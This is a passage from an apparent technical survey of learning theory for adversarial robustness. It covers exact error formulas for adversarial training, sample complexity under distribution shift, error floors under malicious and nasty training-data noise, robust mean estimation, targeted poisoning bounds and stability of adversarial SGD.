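Applying the formula to weights learned from n examples requires only ‖w − w₀‖ and ‖w‖. Javanmard and colleagues calculate both with the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, a 2015 extension of an inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988. Ordinary least squares, the case r = 0, shows how the calculation works.

Let X be the n × p matrix of training inputs, ω the vector of label noise and z = w − w₀ the error in the weights. Least squares minimises the length of Xz − ω. The length of a vector is its largest inner product with any unit vector u, so the problem is to minimise over z the maximum over u of

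u·Xz − u·ω.

The matrix X contains np random numbers, but it enters only through u·Xz. The theorem allows one to replace this term with

‖z‖(g·u) + ‖u‖(h·z),

where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors with n and p entries. If the rest of the expression is convex in z and concave in u, the two problems have the same value in the limit, and their solutions have the same length.

The new problem is easy. Fix the length of z at α. The best u points along αg − ω, which has length close to √n·√(α² + σ²). The best z points away from h and contributes −α√p. What remains is to minimise

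√n·√(α² + σ²) − α√p

over the single number α, and the solution is α² = σ²p/(n − p). The classical exact answer for finite n and p has n − p − 1 in the denominator, so the two already agree closely at p = 1,000.

An exact error formula shows how much another thousand examples would help. With p = 1,000 and σ = 1, going from 2,000 to 3,000 examples lowers the ordinary error of least squares from 2 to 1.5, and another thousand lowers it to 1.33.

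Javanmard and colleagues first solve the adversary's problem, which turns the adversarial training loss into the average of (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + r‖w‖)². The length of w appears inside this loss together with the individual errors, so they treat the errors as a separate variable, make the same replacement and optimise over directions. Averages over many coordinates converge to expectations, and only five unknown numbers remain. A computer can find them quickly because the remaining problem is convex in some of them and concave in the others.

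### Comparing methods

For the example with ‖w₀‖ = σ = 1 and r = 1/2, the calculation gives the following errors.

| Weights | Ordinary error, n = 2p | Adversarial error, n = 2p | Ordinary error, unlimited data | Adversarial error, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.00 | 4.10 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Adversarial training with radius 1/2 | 1.42 | 2.32 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| Always predict 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
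| Best linear weights against this attack | 1.71 | 1.95 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

At n = 2p, adversarial training nearly halves the adversarial error of least squares and also lowers the ordinary error. It penalises long weight vectors, much like ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss. This penalty reduces how much noise the learner fits when the sample is small. With unlimited data the learner fits no noise, so shrinking the weights only raises the ordinary error. Javanmard and colleagues find the same reversal across a range of ratios of n to p. When n is below p, moderate training radii lower the ordinary error, but at n = 10p they barely lower it, and larger radii raise it.

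The last row requires a separate argument, because an exact formula for adversarial training is not a lower bound for other learners. Suppose that w₀ points in a random direction. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of w₀ given the data is ridge regression with a suitable penalty. Shrinking this estimate further, to 29 per cent of its length, gives the lowest average adversarial error of any learner that outputs linear weights. Adversarial training with the matching radius of 1/2 has a much higher error than this, higher even than that of predicting 0. A larger training radius would bring its error just below 2.

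Javanmard and colleagues prove that, as n/p grows without bound, adversarial training with a suitable training radius can reach every optimal tradeoff between ordinary and adversarial error.

Errors measured in simulations also lay close to the formulas' predictions for several ratios n/p. The simulations used gradient descent with p = 1,000 and a test-time attack of radius 1/2. Their inputs were Gaussian, as the formulas assume, so the match confirms that p = 1,000 is large enough for the formulas to be accurate, but not that the model describes real data.

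### Classification

The corresponding model for classification has two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. The length of θ stays fixed as p increases, and a learner needs a number of examples proportional to p. In the earlier example with a million features, the signal grew relative to the noise as p increased, so a single training example could be enough.

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) analyses training that minimises a decreasing convex loss, such as the logistic loss, of the worst-case margin y(w·x) − r‖w‖. The robust accuracy depends on only three properties of w: its inner product with θ, its Euclidean length and its length in the norm that matches the attack. The minimax theorem again gives these as the solution of a problem with a few unknowns.

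The solution changes character at a sharp value of n/p. Below it, some linear classifier is right about every training example even under attack. Above it, no linear classifier is. For a Euclidean attack and noise of variance 1 in each feature, the threshold is the largest value over u of

(1 − u²)/E[max(g + r − u‖θ‖, 0)²],

where g is a standard Gaussian and u is the cosine of the angle between w and θ. If θ = 0, the labels are pure noise and the threshold without an attack is 2, so a linear classifier can typically fit random labels as long as n is below 2p. With ‖θ‖ = 1, the threshold is 3.7 examples per feature without an attack and 1.5 for r = 1/2.

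Below the threshold, training against a Euclidean adversary does not affect ordinary accuracy. The attack subtracts the same amount, r‖w‖, from every margin, so the direction that maximizes the smallest margin is the same for every r. Gradient descent converges to that direction, which is also the support vector machine solution. A coordinatewise attack subtracts an amount that depends on the direction, and training against it lowers ordinary accuracy in this regime. Above the threshold, training against a Euclidean adversary improves ordinary accuracy in the cases that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plot. With coordinatewise attacks, ordinary accuracy rises with the training radius and then falls. In simulations with 400 features, averaged over 100 runs, the theoretical curves nearly match the measured ones.

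Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, extend the analysis to a ridge penalty and to labels that depend randomly on a linear score, as in logistic regression. For coordinatewise attacks, their problem has eight unknowns. They find that the best training radius is typically larger than the adversary's radius at test time and grows as the amount of data shrinks, which agrees with the regression example.

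Taheri and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs in their proofs, but their experiments suggest that the formulas also hold for other distributions without heavy tails. They also prove that, for Euclidean attacks no longer than the class mean, the difference between adversarial training and the best classifier for a known distribution vanishes as n/p grows. For a fixed ratio n/p, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi leave open the question of how good the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy can be, and whether any form of adversarial training attains the best one.

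### When more data hurts

Upper bounds on error fall as n grows, but the error of a particular method can rise. With fewer examples than features, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and least squares conventionally uses the shortest. With p = 1,000 features and ‖w₀‖ = σ = 1, its ordinary error is 2.5 at 500 examples, 10.1 at 900, 11 at 1,100 and 2 at 2,000. The error peaks near n = p because there is little choice among exact fits, and the weight vector must be very long to fit the noise. The same peak appears as features are added with n fixed, a pattern called double descent. Javanmard and colleagues show that it persists under adversarial training and that the peak moves to larger p/n as the training radius grows. Taheri and colleagues find no such peak for classification with the hinge loss, where both ordinary and robust error fall steadily with more data.

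More data can also increase the ordinary loss that a learner incurs by training for robustness. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a learner whose solution can be worked out by hand. The data again come from two Gaussian classes, the loss is −y(w·x), and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a feature has mean μ > 0 in class +1 and −μ in class −1, and let a be the average of y times this feature over the training examples. Ordinary training sets the feature's weight to 1 or −1, matching the sign of a. Training against a coordinatewise attack of radius r adds r times the weight's absolute value to the loss, so it chooses the same weight if |a| exceeds r and 0 otherwise.

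If r is above μ, more data bring a closer to μ and so below r. The robust learner then drops the feature, while the ordinary learner gets its sign right more reliably, so the difference between their ordinary losses keeps growing. If r is below μ, both learners eventually give the feature weight 1, but the ordinary learner does so sooner, so the difference widens before it narrows. For μ = 1 and noise of size 20, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the difference widens until about 1,400 examples at r = 0.5 and about 2,400 at r = 0.9.

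*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies only the robust learner's ordinary loss. When r is above μ, this loss eventually rises with n, for the same reason. The paper also reports an intermediate regime, with r just below μ, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again, but this does not follow from its stated training rule. When r is below μ, each additional example makes it more likely that a exceeds r and less likely that a is below −r, so the loss can only fall. The intermediate regime does appear if a feature with |a| below r gets full weight with the wrong sign instead of weight 0. The same change would explain why the limit Chen and colleagues give for the difference is twice what the rule implies, but it doesn't affect when the difference grows or shrinks.

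Min and colleagues give a second example, which uses the actual error rate. The inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. A classifier sets a threshold height for each column, and among equally good thresholds the learner prefers the one closest to 0. Suppose the adversary can move points by more than 2μ, but not as far as the next column. In a column without data, the threshold stays at 0, so both points are classified correctly unless the adversary moves them. In a column with data, the learner protects the label it has seen more often by moving the threshold past the other point, which is then misclassified even without an attack. As the number of training examples n grows, more columns contain data, and these threshold shifts lower the robust error from 1 to 1/2 but raise the ordinary error from 0 to 1/2.

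### When more parameters hurt

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) extends the exact approach to random-features regression, which uses a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and only trains the output weights. The analysis replaces the network with a noisy linear model and then applies the minimax theorem. It shows that a very large number of parameters can increase the robust error, even after adversarial training, whereas in ordinary regression adding parameters beyond the double-descent peak usually lowers the error again.

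For classification, the effect depends on which attacks one counts. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) distinguish "consistent" attacks, which leave an input's true score unchanged, from attacks that move the input towards the other class. If the true rule is linear and noiseless, a consistent Euclidean attack of radius r causes exactly as much error as an unrestricted attack of radius r·sin φ, where φ is the angle between the learned and the true weights. At 30 degrees, for example, a consistent attack is equivalent to an unrestricted attack of half the radius. As the learner approaches the true rule, consistent attacks become harmless, but unrestricted ones still succeed near the boundary.

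Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact formulas for both kinds of error, including for models with more parameters than the data require. They find that extra parameters can improve overall robustness while making some correctly classified inputs more vulnerable to consistent attacks. These trends can reverse when models become extremely large. The harm in random-features regression therefore does not occur in all large models.

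### The path of stochastic gradient descent

The formulas so far describe the weights at the end of training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracks the weights throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step updates the weights using one new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. As p grows, the adversarial error during training approaches a fixed curve, which one can compute from a system of differential equations. The analysis covers Euclidean attacks on regression and on classification with two Gaussian classes.

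For regression, the formula for the adversarial error already indicates what happens. With k = √(2/π), the gradient of half this error is

(1 + kr‖w‖/s)(w − w₀) + (r² + krs/‖w‖)w.

The first term is the gradient of ordinary least squares multiplied by a factor above 1, and the second is the gradient of a ridge penalty. The factor and the penalty change during training, and for a given r they depend only on the ratio ‖w‖/s. Sabelli proves that, up to dimension-independent constants, the error behaves as it would under ordinary SGD with a changing learning rate and ridge penalty. If the ratio converges, the final weights are those of ridge regression with a fixed penalty. In the example with r = 1/2 and a very small learning rate, the ratio converges to 0.47 and the penalty to 0.93, which gives the weights 0.52w₀ from before.

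Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the best robust weights. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant rate does guarantee this, because the gradient from each example vanishes at the solution. Under attack, the gradient from an example is proportional to |e| + r‖w‖, which stays positive even when the prediction is right. With a constant learning rate, a step therefore overshoots once the weights are close enough to the optimum.

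## Tight bounds for shifted distributions and corrupted training data

Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in 2026 that when an adversary perturbs test inputs, the number of examples needed in the worst case is still of order d/ε. But that number can grow as a higher power of 1/ε if the whole test distribution may shift. If someone tampers with the training data, no amount of data can bring the error below a certain level.

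### Reweighting the test distribution

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own patients, and another hospital with a different mix of patients then uses it. Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the test data. Each example (x, y) has a weight L(x, y) = Q(x, y)/P(x, y), so an example with weight 2 is twice as common under Q as under P. The average weight under P is always 1.

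The Cressie–Read divergence of order k measures how far Q is from P. For k > 1 it is the average, under P, of

(Lᵏ − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

The divergence is zero if all weights are 1, and for k = 2 it is half the variance of the weights. A larger k penalises large weights more heavily. As k approaches 1, the divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The adversary sees the classifier and then picks any Q whose divergence from P is at most ρ. The robust risk of a classifier is its highest error over all these Q. The adversary can change how often inputs occur, but it can't introduce an input that never occurs under P. This setting therefore covers a different mix of patients, but not a new scanner whose images are unlike any in the training data.

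In August 2026, Aigner-Horev and colleagues determined how many examples this kind of robustness requires for every fixed k above 1. Their proof works because classifiers with the same ordinary error have the same robust risk.

To raise the error, the adversary puts more weight on the examples that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose these have probability a under P and the adversary wants to raise this to R. The cheapest way is to give all the mistakes the same weight, R/a, and all the other examples the same weight, (1 − R)/(1 − a). Averaging the weights within each group never increases the divergence, because Lᵏ is a convex function of L. For k = 2, the divergence of this reweighting is (R − a)²/(2a(1 − a)), and setting it equal to ρ gives the robust risk

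R = a + √(2ρa(1 − a)).

Once a reaches 1/(1 + 2ρ), the adversary can make the classifier wrong on every example. Other values of k have no such simple formula, but when a is much smaller than ρ, R is of order ρ^(1/k)·a^(1 − 1/k).

Since R never decreases as a grows, the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample also has the lowest robust risk on it. Plain ERM therefore solves the robust training problem, as earlier work had shown, but the learner needs more data.

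### The realizable rate

In the realizable setting the calculation is short. The robust risk is at most ε exactly when the ordinary error is at most the value of a that gives R = ε. If ρ is above ε, this value is of order

ε^(k/(k − 1))·ρ^(−1/(k − 1)).

A robust learner is thus an ordinary learner with a stricter error target, so the ordinary rate applies with *a* in place of ε. Every learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/*a* examples, and Hanneke's 2015 majority vote attains this bound. If ρ is below ε, the number of examples needed is of the same order as without a shift.

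Take ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. For k = 2, the ordinary error must fall to order 0.01²/0.1 = 0.001, which is a tenth of ε, so the learner needs ten times the ordinary number of examples. For k = 1.5, it must fall to order 0.01³/0.1² = 0.0001, which requires a hundred times the ordinary number. These factors ignore constants, but we can also solve R = ε exactly:

| With ρ = 0.1 | k = 2 | k = 1.5 | KL |
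|---|---|---|---|
| Robust risk if the ordinary error is 1 per cent | 5.4% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Robust risk if the ordinary error is one in a million | 0.045% | 0.18% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary error that gives a robust risk of 1 per cent | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 6 million |
| Factor by which d/ε grows | 22 | 81 | 60,000 |

With d = 1,000, the order of the sample size rises from 100,000 examples in the ordinary case to 2.2 million for k = 2 and 8.1 million for k = 1.5. The adversary gains most from very rare mistakes, because multiplying the weight of a tiny set hardly affects the average of Lᵏ, and affects it even less when k is small. In the standard lower-bound construction, rare points that the learner has not seen can become much more common at test time, so the learner has to see more of them in training.

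### How the gap for k = 2 closed

Zhou and Liu studied the case k = 2 in 2023. Their bounds compare with the new rate as follows, for fixed ρ and up to logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Lower bound, 2023 | Upper bound, 2023 | Rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | d/ε | d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Agnostic | d/ε² | d/ε⁴ | d/ε² |

The old upper bound was tight in the realizable case, and the old lower bound was tight in the agnostic case. The old lower bound for the realizable case was too low because it had the same order as the bound for ordinary learning, and so did not include the effect of the shift on rare mistakes.

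The agnostic upper bound was too high because it combined two worst cases that never occur together. When the ordinary error a is near 0, a small change in it has a large effect on the robust risk. With ρ = 0.1, increasing a from 0 to 1 per cent raises the robust risk by 5.4 points, while increasing it from 20 to 21 per cent raises the risk by only 1.3. The learner would need order d/ε⁴ examples if a change of Δ always had the effect it has near zero, of order √(ρΔ), and if errors could always be estimated only to within √(d/n) from the sample.

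But a sample gives much more precise estimates of small errors than of large ones. For a classifier with ordinary error a, the estimate is off by order √(ad/n), at least when a is above d/n. The slope of the robust risk at a is of order √(ρ/a) when a is well below ρ. Multiplying the two gives an error in the robust risk of order √(ρd/n), which doesn't depend on a. No classifier is therefore much harder to assess than the others, and order d/ε² examples are enough. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this reduces the bound from 100 billion examples to 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

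For general k, the agnostic rate is of order

max(1/ε², ρ^(1/(k − 1))/ε^max(k/(k − 1), 2))·(d + log(1/δ)),

up to logarithms. For k below 2, the slope near zero is steeper than the sample's precision can offset. If ρ is large enough, nearly perfect classifiers are then the hardest to assess, and the agnostic rate has the same order as the realizable one. At k = 1.5, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two terms in the maximum are both 10,000, so the shift has only just begun to matter. At ε = 0.001 it multiplies the agnostic order by ten. For k above 2, the hardest classifiers are those with large errors, and the shift changes the agnostic rate only through a factor that depends on ρ.

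The exponents were already partly known. As Aigner-Horev and colleagues report, Duchi and Namkoong found in 2021 that estimates of robust risk converge at the rate n^(−1/max(k/(k − 1), 2)) for bounded losses, with matching lower bounds in n. The new rates avoid two problems with their results. Their uniform guarantee relies on a measure of a class's richness that can be infinite even when its VC dimension is finite, and their explicit bound grows without limit as ρ goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary learning.

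### What stays loose under distribution shift

In the agnostic setting, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a logarithm. In the realizable setting, the bound for the majority vote has no extra logarithm, but for every d there is a class on which every proper learner needs one. As k approaches 1, the exponent k/(k − 1) goes to infinity, and the proof does not control the constants, which also depend on k.

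Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the rates at the limit, the KL divergence, as an open problem and suspect that they may not be polynomial in 1/ε. Under the KL divergence, a classifier with tiny ordinary error a has a robust risk of about ρ/log(1/a), which falls extremely slowly as a shrinks. The realizable argument still applies, because the robust risk again increases with the ordinary error until it reaches 1. It implies that the number of examples needed is exponential in ρ/ε. In the table, the factor for ε = 0.01 is 60,000, and halving ε to 0.005 raises it to about 1.3 billion. An agnostic learner needs at least as many examples, because it must also handle realizable distributions.

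### Corrupting a fraction of the training set

Now the test data come from the true distribution, but an adversary has changed a fraction η of the training examples. This adversary has two standard versions. Under malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example is clean with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary supplies it. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees all n clean examples and then chooses about ηn of them to replace. In both cases, some classifier in H labels every clean example correctly, and the learner's error is measured on clean test data.

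Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that the lowest error a learner can guarantee under malicious noise is η/(1 − η). To see why it can't do better, suppose two classifiers in H disagree at one input, x*, and agree at another, which has the rest of the probability. Let x* have probability η/(1 − η), or 5.3 per cent for η = 0.05. A training example is a clean copy of x* with probability η. The adversary also controls each example with probability η, and it replaces those it controls with x* and the wrong label. Each example is therefore equally likely to be x* with either label, whichever classifier is true. A learner that settles on one label for x* is wrong there under one of the two classifiers, which gives it an error of at least η/(1 − η).

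ERM attains this floor. The true classifier is wrong on at most a fraction η of the sample, so the classifier ERM picks is too. Even if all its mistakes fall on clean examples, it misclassifies at most a fraction η/(1 − η) of them. The clean examples are independent draws from the true distribution, so uniform convergence extends the bound to new data.

Under nasty noise, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is 2η, or 10 per cent for η = 0.05, as Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved in 2002. Let x* have probability 2η. The adversary flips the label of each copy of x* with probability 1/2, which corrupts the allowed fraction η of the examples and again leaves both labels equally common. It can use a more likely x* than a malicious adversary can because it changes correctly labelled copies instead of only adding to the sample. For the upper bound, ERM makes at most ηn mistakes on the corrupted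 sample. The adversary changed about ηn examples, so the hypothesis ERM chooses makes at most about 2ηn mistakes on the original sample.

These floors do not depend on n, and neither does the term that the attack radius adds to nonparametric rates. Every version of the floor is of order η, so the useful information is the constant in front of η.

### Answering with a coin toss

Both floors rest on the classifier having to give the same answer at x* every time. A randomised classifier, which may toss a coin for each prediction, can be wrong about x* half the time whichever label is true, which halves the error in both examples. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, found the lowest error that randomised classifiers can guarantee under each kind of noise. At η = 0.05 the floors are:

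| Corruption | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 5.3% | η/(2(1 − η)) = 2.6% |
| Nasty | 2η = 10% | 3η/2 = 7.5% |
| Nasty, but the learner knows the input distribution | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |
| Labels only | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |

For malicious noise, Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors showed in 1999 that a randomised learner can halve the error, but only with a sample larger than the whole input space. With a sample size linear in d, they could reduce the error by only one seventh. Blanc's learner halves it with order d/ε² examples, where ε is the excess error over the floor.

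It looks for a randomised classifier h such that, for every c in H, the average number of mistakes h makes on the examples c gets right is at most half the number of examples c gets wrong. The true classifier is in H. It gets all the clean examples right and at most ηn others wrong, so h makes at most ηn/2 mistakes on the clean examples on average, half as many as ERM might.

Blanc proves that such an h exists by treating the problem as a game in which one player picks h and the other picks c. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is enough to find a good h against any known mixture of classifiers. Suppose 60 per cent of the mixture assigns the label 1 to some input. If the example's label is 1, the share of the mixture that is right (0.6) times h's chance of a mistake must be at most half the share that is wrong (0.4), so h must predict 1 with probability at least 2/3. If the label is 0,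 the same calculation shows that h must predict 1 with probability at most 3/4. Any probability between 2/3 and 3/4 therefore works for both labels.

A single classifier drawn at random from the mixture predicts 1 with probability 0.6, which is too low. A majority vote of seven random draws predicts 1 with probability 0.71. When the mixture is almost evenly split, this probability changes slightly too fast as the split changes, while with a vote of five it changes too slowly. Blanc's learner therefore uses the vote of seven with probability 16/19 and a single draw otherwise, which here gives a probability of 0.69 of predicting 1. The learner finds a suitable mixture with on the order of 1/ε runs of ERM.

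The same learner has an error of 3η/2 under nasty noise. It makes about ηn/2 mistakes on the clean examples that survive, and it may be wrong about all ηn examples that the adversary removed. Blanc shows that no learner can avoid the error on removed examples unless it knows how common each input should be. For η = 0.05, suppose inputs A and B each have probability 5 per cent, and 1,000 other inputs share the remaining 90 per cent. The adversary removes almost all copies of B and gives the few that remain the wrong label, so B looks like any of the 1,000 others. It replaces the removed examples with wrongly labelled copies of A until both labels of A are equally common. The learner is wrong about A half the time, which adds 2.5 percentage points to its error. It can't tell which input is B, and distrusting every label would add far more error, so it is also wrong about B, which adds another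 5 points.

A learner that knows the input distribution would detect that B is missing, and its error floor is only η. About d/ε⁴ clean unlabelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors, can replace this knowledge. But Blanc's learner for this case is not computationally efficient, even if each run of ERM takes no time.

The deterministic floors matter less when no single input is common. If the two candidate classifiers disagree on a large set of rare inputs, a deterministic classifier can follow one candidate on half of the set and the other on the rest, which works as well as a coin toss. Blanc proves that deterministic classifiers can come close to the randomised error rates whenever no input is common. In a collection of photographs where no image occurs twice, the floor for nasty noise is therefore closer to 3η/2 than to 2η.

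The table measures error against the true labels. If an adversary corrupts only labels and error is measured against the corrupted labels instead, ERM comes within ε of η without randomness. As with the earlier robust benchmarks, the definition of error alone can account for a factor of two.

### What efficient learners tolerate

Searching all of H gives an error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise. For efficient algorithms, the comparison depends on whether the learner has to work for every input distribution. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, prove that if it does, nasty noise is hardly worse. They convert any efficient learner with error τ under malicious noise into an efficient one with error about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Setting τ to η/(1 − η) gives 2η, and setting it to half that gives 3η/2. The lower bound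 for nasty noise therefore shows that the conversion can't add less error.

The difference can be arbitrarily large if the learner only has to handle one fixed input distribution. Assuming that one-way functions exist, which most of cryptography also requires, Blanc and colleagues construct a class for every factor r. An efficient algorithm can learn this class to high accuracy with malicious noise in a fraction η of the data, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51 per cent accuracy with nasty noise in a fraction η/r. The statistical floors for the two kinds of noise differ by at most a factor of about two.

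The factor r shrinks to two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label does not affect their output. A malicious adversary can then imitate replacing an example by adding the replacement and a copy of the original with its label flipped, which cancels the original. So an efficient algorithm of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Blanc and colleagues show, again assuming one-way functions exist, that this factor of two is necessary.

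### The mean of a Gaussian

Floors also appear in estimation problems, where the answer is a number or a vector. Suppose a fraction 1 − η of the data is Gaussian with unknown mean θ and variance 1 in each of p coordinates, and the rest is arbitrary. The best possible error in Euclidean distance is of order

√(p/n) + η.

The first term is the error of the sample mean on clean data. The second is easiest to see in one dimension, where even the constant is known. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is η/(1 − η) for two Gaussians with means −m and m, the adversary can fill in the difference so that the data look the same in both cases. For η = 0.05 this happens at m = 0.066, so every estimator is off by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases.

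The median attains this value. In the worst case, all the arbitrary data lie far to the right, so the median of the whole sample is the point below which 0.5/0.95, or 52.6 per cent, of the Gaussian lies. This point is 0.066 above the mean. The constant in this floor is therefore known exactly, as it is for the classification floors. If the adversary can also remove clean data, the same two arguments give a floor of 0.126.

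In p dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate can give an error of 0.066 in every coordinate at once, which puts the estimate 0.66 away from the true mean θ when p = 100. A better estimator uses the median in every direction. Half-spaces have VC dimension p + 1, so every half-space contains the right share of the clean data up to order √(p/n). The median of the data along any direction is then within some distance b of the true mean along that direction, with b of order √(p/n) + η. The estimator picks any point that is within b of the median in every direction. At least one such point exists, because θ meets the condition, and any two such points are at most 2b apart, so the estimate is within 2b of θ. For p = 100 and η = 0.05, √(p/n) falls to 0.066 at about 23,000 examples, and beyond that more data helps little.

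The obvious way to check every direction takes time exponential in p, so efficient algorithms use the variance instead. If a fraction η of the data shifts the mean by s in some direction, those points must lie about s/η from the true mean on average, which adds about s²/η to the variance in that direction. An algorithm can find the direction with the largest variance, remove the outliers and repeat. Diakonikolas and co-authors used this idea in 2016 to reach an error of order η√(log(1/η)) when n is large enough.

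The extra factor arises if the adversary can also remove clean data. Suppose it takes the lowest 5 per cent of the data along one direction and moves it to 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The sample mean shifts by 0.21, but the average squared distance from the true mean stays at 1, so checking the variance doesn't reveal the corruption. In 2017 Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that algorithms which use the data only through estimated averages can't improve on η√(log(1/η)) in polynomial time, which is evidence that no efficient algorithm can. If the adversary can only add data, efficient algorithms do reach order η. The gap between the statistical limit and what efficient algorithms attain is small here, since √(ln(1/η)) is only 1.7 at η = 0.05.

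For more complicated families of distributions, much less is known. Boushehrian and Najafi (2025), in *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations*, study an adversary who alters at most s examples and moves each coordinate by at most C. For mixtures of m Gaussians in p dimensions, their upper bound for an accuracy of ε in total variation distance is of order

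s·m·p²/ε² + p·s²·log(1 + C)/ε²,

up to logarithms and the dependence on δ. The second term grows with the square of s, so the bound only covers an s of at most order ε√(n/p). With p = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million examples, that is about 30 altered examples before constants. A fixed fraction such as 5 per cent would be 50,000, so this guarantee does not determine the floor for Gaussian mixtures.

### Poisoning aimed at one input

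In the examples so far, the adversary corrupts the training set once to raise the learner's average error. In targeted poisoning, the adversary knows which test input x the learner will face and corrupts the training set to cause a mistake there. The error is the probability that the adversary succeeds on a random x when it can choose a new attack for each x. Hanneke and co-authors proved in 2022 that the lowest achievable error in the realizable setting is then of order dη instead of η.

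A version of the rare-points construction shows why the bound depends on d. Suppose H shatters d points, where d − 1 rare points have probability η/2 each and the last point has the remaining probability. A coin toss decides the label of each rare point. A large sample contains about ηn/2 copies of each rare point, and the adversary can replace ηn examples, which is twice as many. When the test input is a rare point, the adversary replaces all its copies, and the learner has to guess the label. The error is therefore at least (d − 1)η/4. An untargeted adversary would have to spread the same budget over all the rare points.

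The upper bound comes from splitting the training set into 4ηn blocks of 1/(4η) examples each, training an ordinary learner on each block and taking a majority vote. The adversary can corrupt at most a quarter of the blocks, so the vote is wrong at x only if at least another quarter of the blocks would lead to a mistake at x without any corruption. The learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has expected error at most d/m when trained on m examples, so each clean block gives an expected error of at most 4dη. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a quarter of the clean blocks give a wrong prediction at a random x is at most 16dη.

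Suppose d = 1,000 and the adversary alters 100 of ten million examples, so η = 0.00001. The lower bound on the error under untargeted nasty noise is 2η, or 0.002 per cent. A targeted adversary can force an error of at least 0.25 per cent, more than a hundred times as much. The vote guarantees only that the error is at most 16 per cent, so the upper and lower bounds for the targeted case have the same order, but their constants differ by a factor of 64.

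## What the bounds say about networks trained in practice

Splitting the training set into blocks protects against poisoning because a few altered examples can change only a few votes. The idea that no single example should matter much also gives bounds for networks trained with SGD. These bounds describe a training procedure rather than the best classifier in a class, so they are closer to what practitioners run.

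### Stability

A training procedure is uniformly stable at level s if replacing any one of the n training examples changes the trained model's expected loss on every possible example by at most s, where the expectation is over the randomness in training.

A stable procedure can't do much better on its training data than on new data. Suppose we train one network on the sample and another after replacing example i with a fresh one. The loss on example i is a training loss for the first network and a test loss for the second, which wasn't trained on it. These two losses differ by at most s on average, and averaging over i shows that the gap between expected training and test loss is also at most s.

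Hardt, Recht and Singer used this argument for ordinary SGD in 2016. They assumed that the loss is convex in the weights w, changes by at most L per unit of distance, and has a gradient that changes gradually. They compared two SGD runs that make the same random choices on training sets of n examples, where the sets differ in one example. When both runs draw the same example, a small enough step never moves their weights further apart. About once in n steps they draw the example that differs, and with learning rate a, that step adds at most 2aL to the distance between their weights. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2aLT/n, so the expected difference in loss is at most 2aL²T/n.

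An adversary can push the two runs apart even when they draw the same example. For instance, suppose a model with a single weight w predicts wx, and the loss is half the squared error. The example has x = 1 and label 1, and the adversary can move x by up to 0.1. If w is slightly positive, the adversary lowers x to 0.9, and if w is slightly negative, it raises x to 1.1. The gradient jumps from −1.1 to −0.9 as w rises past zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, two runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to about 0.091 and 0.109, so the distance between them grows about ninefold in one step.

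Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, limit the size of this jump. If the gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most K per unit change in the input, the adversary adds at most J = 2Kr to the difference between two gradients. (In the example K = 1 and J = 0.2, which is exactly the jump.) Each step can then separate the runs by a further aJ, and for convex losses the gap between test and training loss is at most

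aLT(J + 2L/n).

The second term is the ordinary one. The first doesn't contain n, so more data does not reduce it.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, had used a bound for arbitrary non-smooth convex losses, under which the two runs stay within order aL(√T + T/n) of each other. Xiao and colleagues object that this bound doesn't depend on r, so it stays large even if the attack is negligible. But their own bound grows faster with T. For L = K = 1 and r = 8/255, J is 0.063, and their bound is smaller only for about the first 250 steps, ignoring constants.

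Both papers also give lower bounds. Xiao and colleagues construct losses for which the runs separate by at least order a(J√T + LT/n). This lower bound matches their upper bound in J but not in T. If we take the smaller of the two upper bounds at each T, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about L/J, which is 16 in the example.

### Unstable weights and test error

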